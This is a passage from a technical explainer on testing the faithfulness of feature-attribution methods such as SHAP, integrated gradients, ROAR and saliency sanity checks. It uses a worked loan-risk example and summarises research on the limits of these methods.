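With the zero baseline, integrated gradients gave the loan applicant scores of (4, 8, −2), so we remove missed payments first, then debt, then years in the job. The risk score goes from 10 to −2, −2 and 0, an average of −1.3 without the starting score. In the opposite order it goes to 12, 0 and 0, an average of 4. The insertion averages are 7.3 for the first order and 2 for the opposite order, so the first order does better on both tests. But the plain gradient, (4, 12, −1), and gradient times input, (12, 24, −2), rank the features the same way and so get the same results. The curves test only the ranking, so a method can do well on them even if the sizes of its scores are badly wrong.

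Two related tests judge a selection R of important features, such as the top two:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R).

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the output depended on the selected features. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the selected features support the output by themselves.

If we select only missed payments for the loan applicant, comprehensiveness is 12 and sufficiency is 10. If we add debt, sufficiency improves to −2 but comprehensiveness stays at 12, so it doesn't show that debt was needed too. A feature can also have perfect sufficiency without being needed. If a lender refuses anyone with high debt or a bad payment record, high debt has a perfect sufficiency of 0 for an applicant with both, even though the bad payment record alone would lead to refusal. Its comprehensiveness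 is also 0, the same as for a feature that the lender never looks at.

Another version draws random sets of features and calculates the correlation between each set's total score and the drop in output when we remove the set. Scores can also pass this test with the wrong sizes. Removing one feature at a time lowers the risk score by 12, 12 and −2, and the Shapley values (6, 6, −2) correlate perfectly with these drops, even though the first two values are half the size of the corresponding drops.

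In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write eight tests of this family in one notation. They show that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third test, infidelity, can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from another of the three, so the choice of test needs its own justification.

### Infidelity and the size of the change

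Infidelity does test the sizes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the scores as a forecast of how the output responds to a change in the input, and measure the average squared error of that forecast:

infidelity = E[ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ].

Here the vector I lists how much we subtract from each feature, φ lists each feature's score per unit of input, and E is the average over the changes we test. To get I·φ, we multiply each feature's change by its score and add up the results.

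The gradient is already per unit. To convert integrated gradients, we divide each score by the feature's distance from the baseline, which turns (4, 8, −2) into (4/3, 4, −1). The two forecasts for the loan applicant are then:

| Change | Actual fall in risk score | Forecast from gradient | Squared error | Forecast from integrated gradients | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features to zero | 10 | 34 | 576 | 10 | 0 |
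| Debt alone to zero | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 64 |
| One fewer missed payment | 9 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
| Missed payments down by 0.1 | 1.17 | 1.2 | 0.0009 | 0.4 | 0.5929 |

Integrated gradients gives exactly the right change in the model's output when all the inputs are removed, while the gradient's estimate is far off. The gradient is more accurate for a small change in missed payments. It is also more accurate when debt alone is removed, because the formula is linear in debt, so its slope stays the same all the way to zero.

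Yeh and colleagues prove that this is a general pattern. Several familiar methods have the lowest possible infidelity for one particular kind of change:

- If we change one feature by a tiny amount, the gradient is best.
- If we move every feature to the baseline together, any scores that satisfy completeness are best.
- If we remove one feature at a time, the scores from one-at-a-time removal are best.
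- If we remove random sets with the weights that KernelSHAP uses, Shapley values are best.

A researcher who tests a method with the kind of change it was built on will therefore tend to find that it performs best. The second case is also very easy to pass. Scores of (0, 0, 5) per unit would still have an infidelity of 0, even though they would give all 10 points to years in the job, the one feature that lowered the applicant's risk.

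For images, Yeh and colleagues recommend removing square patches instead of scattered pixels, since the surrounding pixels reveal most of what a single missing pixel contained.

### When removal produces strange inputs

All these tests rely on the model's output for inputs with missing features, and such inputs are often unlike its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An image network classified 76.68% of intact test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network had failed largely because it had never seen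 such pictures.

A deletion curve that falls steeply may therefore reflect the damage done to the input rather than the quality of the ranking. Hooker and colleagues showed this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quickly, so the ranking would have passed a deletion test.

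Their remedy, ROAR, stands for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A bigger fall means a better ranking.

With the artificial data, accuracy now held until the 12 uninformative features had gone, as it should. On photographs the results were a shock. After the removal of 90% of pixels from ImageNet, the retrained networks had these accuracies:

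| How the removed pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| By an edge filter that ignores the network | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41% |

Three established methods did worse than chance, and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. Like SmoothGrad, the two best methods use noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the slopes before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

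The three methods failed partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, which put strong evidence against a class last. When they squared the scores before ranking, the three methods did slightly better than chance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these methods still did far worse than the two best ones.

#### What ROAR measures

Step 4 uses a different network from the one that produced the scores. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, it is much less safe to infer that the original network didn't use those pixels. When two features carry the same information and the original model uses only one, the new model can switch to the other after the first is removed, which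 makes a correct high score for the first look like a mistake. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR reveals more about which features matter in the data set than about one particular model.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, a clue the old network never had. If a method removes exactly the pixels showing each dog, the new network can learn to recognize dogs by the shape of the hole.

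The test also seems to favour smooth maps. In a later run on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing pixels selected with integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth, was among the best methods. The paper's own method did slightly worse but caught up once the researchers blurred its maps. Blurring adds no information about the network. It probably helps because the test then removes whole regions, while scattered removal leaves neighbouring pixels from which a new network can recover what is missing. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) examines such weaknesses in ROAR and in ROAD, a newer variant that avoids retraining by filling the gaps with values blended from nearby pixels.

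ROAR also takes a lot of computation. The 2018 study trained five networks on each of 540 altered data sets. Training the original model with masks, as Madsen and colleagues did for Steerling-8B, avoids both this computation and the switch to another model.

### Scrambling the model

Another test takes much less computation and checks whether the scores depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can do no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map of a medical scan looks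 the same when the network has been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's scores by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines in a picture without using any network.

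For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores changed, and the correlation between the signed rankings dropped to zero almost immediately. With a black baseline, both methods give black pixels a score of zero, so a white digit on a black background shows up in the map of any network. Someone who looked only at the picture could mistake the map of a useless network for a sensible explanation.

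#### Criticism of the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributes some of the failures to the choice of images. If a picture contains only a digit, the trained network's map should highlight the digit, and the map for a random network that responds to any object will highlight it too. The two maps then agree even if the method is sound.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right answer would differ from what an untrained network picks out. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for this network and both objects for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation also passed when the task was to spot whether the lower half of a digit was missing. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by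 eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but they at least knew what the maps ought to show. The plain gradient also passed, so they suspect that the test, done carefully, is too easy to separate good methods from mediocre ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to grading attribution methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomized. They prove that maps of unrelated random noise score close to the best possible result on a standard measure of image similarity. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them look sensitive to the weights.

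Binder and colleagues also show that a randomised network may keep much of its old behaviour. Many image networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When they randomised one layer of such a network, its raw scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly change. Even without skip connections, the early layers stay intact until the randomisation reaches them, and if they don't respond to a patch of grass, the later layers can't either.

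Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea, but only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect. Not all researchers have followed this advice. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and reports one minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after. It treats larger values as greater dependence on what the network learned, although pure noise would score almost 1.

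Some failures still count against a method despite this criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that the maps from its version of LRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Those layers use the patterns the network has detected to choose between classes. A map that doesn't change when they are randomised can't show why the network chose one class over another, though it may show which patterns the network detected.

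Guided backpropagation failed the original randomisation test but passed the revised one. It did worse than random guessing in ROAR. Binder and colleagues ran a different removal test, which replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies, and there it clearly beat both the gradient and integrated gradients.

### Planting the answer

Conflicts like this are hard to settle because nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary network. Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing the data so that only certain features can matter. Ribeiro and colleagues did this by using images with snow behind every wolf, and the long-text tasks that compared FlashTrace with AttnLRP took the same approach. Such tests can show both what a method misses and what it wrongly highlights.

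A test with a planted answer is only as reliable as the evidence that the model uses that answer. Yona and Greenfeld used accuracy as this evidence. Their digit network was right 99% of the time, which would have been impossible if it had relied on the wrong object. Their network for pairs of photographs reached only about 77%, so it could have used other cues in some of the pictures.

Synthetic images give more control. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses 40,000 small images, each with a Tetris-like shape on a noisy background. The shape determines the class, so its pixels are the correct answer. The paper also uses brain scans with artificial lesions, which have less regular outlines and are surrounded by realistic anatomy. In the hardest Tetris images, the noise is smoothed, which makes the background pixels correlate with those of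 the shape. A network can then use the background to estimate the noise on top of the shape and subtract it.

#### Features that only cancel noise

A feature that helps in this way is a suppressor variable. It doesn't predict the outcome by itself, but it improves the prediction by letting the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model has to adjust for age.

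We can add invented numbers. Suppose healthy blood pressure is 100 plus half the person's age, and the disease adds 20. The best model is then

f = pressure − 100 − age/2,

which gives 20 for the sick and 0 for the healthy. A 60-year-old with a pressure of 150 gets 20. If we compare this patient with a healthy 40-year-old, whose pressure is 120, blood pressure scores 30 and age scores −10. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with that baseline agree, because the model is linear. A doctor might conclude that being older had protected the patient, but in this example the disease is equally common at every age.

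Haufe and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same definition of importance in a two-feature example. By April 2026, the methods found to fail this standard included the gradient, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. In experiments, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also found that many popular methods performed poorly on linear data with known answers. Suppressors can also get large scores, because the best linear model can give them arbitrarily large weights.

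Some of these scores do reflect the model. The model in the example subtracts half the age, and a score of zero would hide that. If we change only the age on the patient's record, the output changes. If the patient actually grows older, their blood pressure normally rises too and the output stays the same, which is why Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model "uses" age. Their standard is right for a scientist looking for signs of disease, but it gives the wrong answer to an engineer who wants to know what would happen if the age column contained errors.

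The 12 uninformative features in the artificial data of Hooker and colleagues were suppressors too. All 16 features contained a shared disturbance, and the best linear model would use the 12 to help cancel it in the other four. Removing them therefore harmed the trained model's predictions. The steep deletion curve correctly showed that this model needed the 12 features, but it was misleading about which features carried information on the label. Retraining hid the model's dependence on the 12 because a new model could cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone.

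For the same reason, deletion tests can't detect errors about suppressors. Haufe and colleagues list pixel flipping, an early deletion test, among the procedures that assign importance to suppressors.

### Changing the input slightly

If two applicants are almost identical and the model treats them alike, we would expect similar explanations. Yeh and colleagues measure the largest change in the scores within a small distance r of the input:

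max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ r,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, such as the square root of the sum of their squares. In practice, they draw random inputs near x and take the largest change they find.

A low max-sensitivity is not evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that gives every applicant the same scores has the best possible max-sensitivity, 0. Dividing all the scores by ten also divides max-sensitivity by ten, so scores from methods with different scales need to be rescaled before their max-sensitivities are compared.

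A high result can also mislead, because the scores may have changed for a good reason. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image. The noisy copies looked similar to the original, but the network misclassified about half of them. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. Different scores for the misclassified copies would reveal a weakness in the network, not in the attribution method.

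Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare the original input only with nearby inputs that get almost the same raw score for the same class. They train a generative model to produce such images. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for a well-trained network and a badly trained one. An older stability measure, by contrast, put integrated gradients last for one network and fourth for the other.

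A model can still give similar outputs for different reasons. Someone with a debt of 25,000, two missed payments and no time in the present job has a risk score of 2.5·2² − 0 = 10, the same as our applicant. The correct Shapley values are (5, 5, 0) for this person and (6, 6, −2) for our applicant.

A more stable method can also be less faithful. In the experiments by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest correlation between its scores and the effects of removal. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging scores over nearby inputs usually made them more stable and lowered their infidelity, as long as the averaging wasn't too wide. The effect on faithfulness probably depends on how much we smooth, so it makes sense to measure both properties whenever we do.

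A related test changes how the data are recorded without changing the model's behaviour. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it among the tests that alter the model. Since the outputs stay the same, any change in the explanation is unwanted. Suppose the lender adds 5 to everyone's years in the job and changes the formula to subtract 5 again, so every risk score stays the same. The applicant's gradient for that feature is still −1, but gradient times input goes from −2 to −7. Integrated gradients also goes from −2 to −7 if the baseline stays at zero, but it remains at −2 if we move the baseline to 5 along with the data.

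Passing all of these tests is weaker evidence when the developer has something to hide, because a developer can build a model that yields innocuous scores.

### A sensible order

Evaluators save work by running quick tests that can only reject a method before tests that need more interpretation.

1. **Decide which change matters to the reader.** A tiny adjustment, the removal of one feature and the removal of everything can each favour a different method, so we should choose before seeing any results.
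2. **Check the calculation.** Scores that should satisfy completeness must add up, and a method that samples at random should give nearly the same scores when we repeat it.
3. **Randomise the model.** If the scores barely change although the predictions do, we can stop. Otherwise the method goes through, without a grade for how much its scores changed.
4. **Plant an answer** in data that resemble the real data, and include a suppressor if readers are likely to take the scores as facts about the world.
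5. **Test the scores on the real model** with the change from step 1. We should include a random ranking for comparison and try at least two ways of filling the gaps. If the winner depends on how we fill them, the test hasn't settled the matter.
6. **Compare stability** only among methods that have got this far, using inputs with similar outputs.

ROAR belongs in this sequence only if the question is about the data and there is enough computing power to train many models.

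For the refused applicant, the change that matters might be one fewer missed payment, which would lower the risk score by 9. The gradient predicts a fall of 12 and integrated gradients a fall of 4, so the gradient does better on step 5, although running the formula again would give the exact answer.

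## What cannot be inferred from the scores

Even a correctly computed score can lead to a wrong conclusion, as in the single-feature example from Kumar and colleagues. Take a similar model with one feature z and the output

f(z) = 1 − (z − 1)².

The output rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1 and then falls. At z = 1.5 it is 0.75. With a baseline of 0, every method that satisfies completeness gives z a score of +0.75, because no other feature can share the difference. But the slope at 1.5 is −1, so someone who raises z because of its positive score will lower the output. At z = 2 the score is 0, although the slope is even steeper, at −2.

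The model f(z) = z/2 also gives an output of 0.75 and a score of +0.75 at z = 1.5, but in this model raising z raises the output. Since both models produce the same score, nobody can tell from the score alone which way to change z to increase the output.

### A theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result and treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user has two descriptions of how the model behaves near some input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". The user sees only the scores and chooses a description by any rule, which may include tossing a coin.

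Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first description when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user switches to the second when that is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the description. The theorem is that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already gives a sum of 1 (½ + ½), as does always choosing the second description (0 + 1). No way of interpreting the scores can guarantee a better result than ignoring them.

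The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. This linearity condition requires that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP with the marginal value function meet both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version of SHAP but did not prove one.

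The set of possible models must also be flexible enough that, for any behaviour the user asks about near the input, some model behaves that way there and is piecewise linear further out. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition because they compute piecewise linear functions. Part of the baseline must also lie outside the region the user asks about.

The proof changes the model far from the input. Suppose we only care about z between 1 and 2, and want to explain the output at 1.5 with a baseline of 0.

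- Model A rises with a slope of 1 in this region, from 0.25 to 1.25. Below z = 1, a straight line connects it to an output of 0 at z = 0.
- Model B falls with a slope of −1, from 1.25 to 0.25. Below z = 1, a steeper line connects it to the same output of 0 at z = 0.

Both models output 0.75 at z = 1.5, so both get a score of +0.75. We could also give model A a score of −5 by changing its line to reach 5.75 at z = 0, while leaving it unchanged between 1 and 2. Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any score. For several features, the proof adds functions like these together, and linearity keeps their scores separate.

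### What this means for advice and for spurious features

An applicant who wants a different decision needs to know whether to raise or lower a feature. An engineer who suspects a network relies on a watermark in X-ray images needs to know whether changing the watermark changes the output. The theorem covers both questions, so neither has a guarantee that SHAP or integrated gradients will do better than guessing.

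Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues drew such a conclusion. They took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns features with more than a few possible values, and a rule either applies or doesn't. But the inference is unsafe for yes-or-no features too, as we saw with the small decision tree whose deciding feature had a Shapley value of zero.

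For small enough changes, the gradient does answer the engineer's question, because it doesn't depend on a baseline.

Because a worst-case theorem could still leave the scores useful for most models, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages over a simple family, f(z) = a·zⁿ − z, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They found that the score and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. For example, suppose n = 2, z = 1, and the baseline values average 0 and their squares average ¾. The score is then a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs are opposite whenever a is between ½ and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

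### The experiments

They then tested small neural networks on three image collections and five tabular data sets, which covered wines, credit approval, chess positions, proteins and the age of shellfish. For each data set, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and explained each network's predictions on 20 test examples.

They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. From these records, they determined whether the output was higher on average after raising the feature than after lowering it, and whether the output varied unusually much. They then checked how well the scores predicted these correct answers, using 40 thresholds for what counted as a high score.

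SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but not on others. On images, every method was close to guessing.

Some of the failures may come from the experiment's rule for reading the scores, which was that a high score means raising the feature would raise the output. Even in a linear model, this rule works only for values above the baseline, because a feature with a positive weight gets a negative score when its value is below the baseline. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was the minimum of the data than when it was the average, which many values lay below. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of reading the scores.

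The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. If we know that a model is linear, we can recover a feature's weight by dividing its score by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline, unless that difference is zero. But most people who use SHAP do so because their model isn't linear, and the theorem still applies if we only limit how steep the model can be.

### Running the model instead

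Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. To test whether the model responds to certain features, we can repeatedly change them at random and check whether the output ever changes. This test never detects an effect that isn't there, but it can miss one that appears only for certain changes.

The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features we change together. Suppose we want to detect an effect of at least 1% on the output from changes of up to 5% in the features, and we know that the output never changes by more than the largest change in a feature. With one feature, a random change reveals the effect at least 40% of the time, so five runs give at least a 92% chance of finding it. With ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the worst-case chance per run is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. A 90%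 chance of finding the effect then takes roughly 20,000 runs, and with twenty features it takes about 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no other way of choosing the inputs does much better in the worst case.

Most people have a narrower question, such as what the model would predict without the watermark. An engineer can answer that by erasing the watermark and running the model once.

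### Useful advice can't always be stable

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust, whether or not it satisfies completeness. An attribution provides recourse if moving the input in the direction of the scores leads to a good enough outcome whenever the person can reach one. It is robust if the scores change gradually with the input, without jumps.

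Their example comes from van Erven's failed attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. Suppose a website accepts a photo only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's. The website accepts the photo if x² is at least 4, and the user can change x by at most 3.

- If x is between −2 and −1, only lowering it works, so the score must be negative.
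- If x is between 1 and 2, only raising it works, so the score must be positive.
- If x is between −1 and 1, both directions work.

A score that changes gradually from negative to positive must pass through zero somewhere between −1 and 1. A score of zero indicates no change, although two changes would work at that point. The gradient, 2x, is zero at x = 0. When Fokkema and colleagues tested a rejected photo of this kind, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave every pixel a score of zero.

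Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, always find a workable change if there is one, but their advice jumps at x = 0, where someone slightly lighter than the background is advised to become lighter still and someone slightly darker to become darker. I don't find the jump very worrying, since both people get advice that works, but it means that a stability test can penalise an explanation for being useful.

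Both properties are possible if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but the loan formula does not. Someone with no debt, four missed payments and two years in the job scores −2, and so does someone with a debt of 60,000, no missed payments and two years in the job. The lender accepts both, but our refused applicant is exactly halfway between them.

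Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first when the two properties conflict. They also suggest giving people a set of options instead of a single direction. A set can change gradually where a single recommendation would have to change abruptly. For example, the website could tell the user that either a lighter or a darker background would work.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

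So far the model has stayed the same while the input changed. Developers also retrain their models, and two equally accurate models can rely on different features. In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that this limits what a ranking of strongly correlated features can achieve. They define three properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher score.
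- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training could produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the prediction.

Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and training sometimes produces a model that relies more on income and sometimes one that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must place one above the other. If it places income first and is stable, income comes first for every model. But a faithful ranking places the ratio first for a model that relies more on the ratio. The same conflict arises if the ranking places the ratio first, so no ranking of these two inputs can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

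The proof is short, so the result depends mostly on how often training produces such conflicting models. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree models on each of 77 public data sets and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP scores. In 52 data sets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the retrainings. A data set counts even if both features in its only such pair hardly matter, so the survey doesn't support their introduction's suggestion that the most important feature changed in 68% of cases.

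Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, differed clearly in importance and swapped in only 2%. In real data from LendingClub, no correlated pair was unstable. But in a simulation with five related kinds of income, the top reason for refusal changed for 43.2% of refused applicants depending on which of 25 models produced the scores.

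#### Averaging and ties

The proposed remedy is to train several models, average their scores and report a tie when the difference between two features is small compared with its variation between models. This gives up completeness in order to gain stability. The number of models needed to keep the risk of a wrong order at 5% is about

2.71 · σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the average difference between the two features' scores and σ is its standard deviation across models.

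For perimeter and area, this comes to about 120 models. With averages of 25 models, the pair still changed order 29.8% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report that the rate fell to zero with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models for this test, so every average probably used the same 50 models.

Averaging also changes what the scores explain. An average suits a scientist looking for important measurements, who wants a conclusion that holds when the model is retrained. But only one model judged a refused applicant, and an average over 25 would mostly describe models that had no part in the decision.

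The main results concern global importance, which is averaged over many cases. The short proof also applies to one person's scores if two possible models rank that person's features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues argue that local rankings are on average at least as unstable as global ones, but their argument assumes that differences between models are independent of differences between people.

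Their paper also wrongly describes the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and the theorem is about what readers can't learn from such methods.

### Which conclusions are safe

Many mistakes come from inferring too much from a score of zero. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish a feature that never affects the model's output, one that has no effect near a particular input, and one for which the output's slope is zero at that input. For smooth models, each property implies the next but not the previous one. A zero gradient establishes only that the slope is zero at that input, and a zero from SHAP or integrated gradients doesn't establish any of the three.

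The table assumes that the scores are free of calculation errors.

| Conclusion | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output | Safe | For methods that satisfy completeness |
| A tiny increase in this feature would raise the output | Safe | If the gradient is positive and the other features stay fixed |
| The model uses this feature, because its score isn't zero | Safe | For gradients, integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values, but not conditional ones |
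| Removing this feature would lower the output by its score | Conditional | For one-at-a-time removal, or for SHAP and integrated gradients if the features don't interact, with the same baseline |
| Raising this feature would raise the output, because its score is positive | Conditional | For SHAP and integrated gradients, if the model is linear and the value is above a single baseline |
| This feature mattered more than that one | Conditional | Only in the sense fixed by the method, the output and the baseline |
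| A retrained model would rank the features the same way | Conditional | If several retrained models agree |
| The model ignores this feature, because its score is zero | Unsafe | Effects can cancel out, or the value can equal the baseline |
| Changing the top feature is the best way to get another decision | Unsafe | The scores don't show which changes are possible or large enough |
| This feature is associated with the outcome | Unsafe | The model may use it only to cancel noise in another feature |
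| This feature causes the outcome | Unsafe | The scores describe the model, and causal claims need further evidence |

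## Why methods and tests disagree about faithfulness

Our loan applicant now has nine attributions for the same risk score of 10:

| Method | Debt | Missed payments | Years in job | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, zero baseline | 12 | 12 | −2 | How far does the risk score fall if this feature alone goes to zero? |
| Removal, typical approved applicant | 8 | 9 | 0 | How far does it fall if this feature alone takes the approved applicant's value? |
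| Gradient | 4 | 12 | −1 | How fast does it rise as this feature increases slightly? |
| LIME, spread 1 | 5 | 12 | −1 | What is the average slope among fairly similar inputs? |
| LIME, spread 3 | 13 | 12 | −1 | What is the average slope over a wide range of inputs, many of them impossible? |
| Shapley, zero baseline | 6 | 6 | −2 | What does the feature add on average, over every order of switching from zero? |
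| Shapley, typical approved applicant | 5 | 6 | 0 | What does it add on average, starting from the approved applicant? |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 4 | 8 | −2 | What does it add as all features grow together from zero? |
| Integrated gradients, typical approved applicant | 4.7 | 6.3 | 0 | What does it add as all features move together from the approved applicant's values? |

Every row is a correct answer to a particular question, and most rows don't contradict each other. The gradient and LIME give scores in points per unit of a feature, while the other methods give scores in points, so debt scores 4 in both the gradient row and an integrated gradients row only by coincidence.

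Missed payments come first in six rows, tie for first in two and come second in one. Treating this as a vote would be a mistake because the result depends on which rows we include. The gradient and LIME rankings also depend on the units in which the lender records debt.

Removal, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give years in the job a score of −2 with the zero baseline, because that feature doesn't interact with the others. They differ only in how they treat the product of debt and missed payments. *GRANITE* (2026), which presents a method for finding regions of inputs where explanations agree, defines disagreement as a difference in how methods replace missing features or treat interactions. Its example also shows that correlated features can cause disagreement without any interaction. If people who had been in their jobs longer tended to miss fewer payments, conditional Shapley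 values could give years in the job a score other than −2.

### How often it happens

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always explained a prediction with more than one method, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. They said two methods disagreed when they chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave a feature opposite signs. Different scores alone didn't bother them, since 24 thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. One remembered a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

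Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same rank. How much two methods disagree depends on the measure. For our applicant, the gradient and LIME at spread 3 have the same top two features but in the opposite order, so feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0. The rank correlation over all three features is 0.5.

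They then compared six methods on four data sets. One model was a neural network that used seven features to predict whether a commercial tool called COMPAS would rate a defendant as high risk. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 14 had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that for those defendants the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. But the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which also measures slopes, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, which also multiplies slopes by the size of a feature or its change. Methods disagreed more when only one of them multiplied, as we would expect from methods that measure different things.

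On news texts, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict, because if two lists are identical except that one has an extra word at the top, every later word is one place off and rank agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues also tried measures that give credit for near misses, but found only slightly less disagreement. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same image regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

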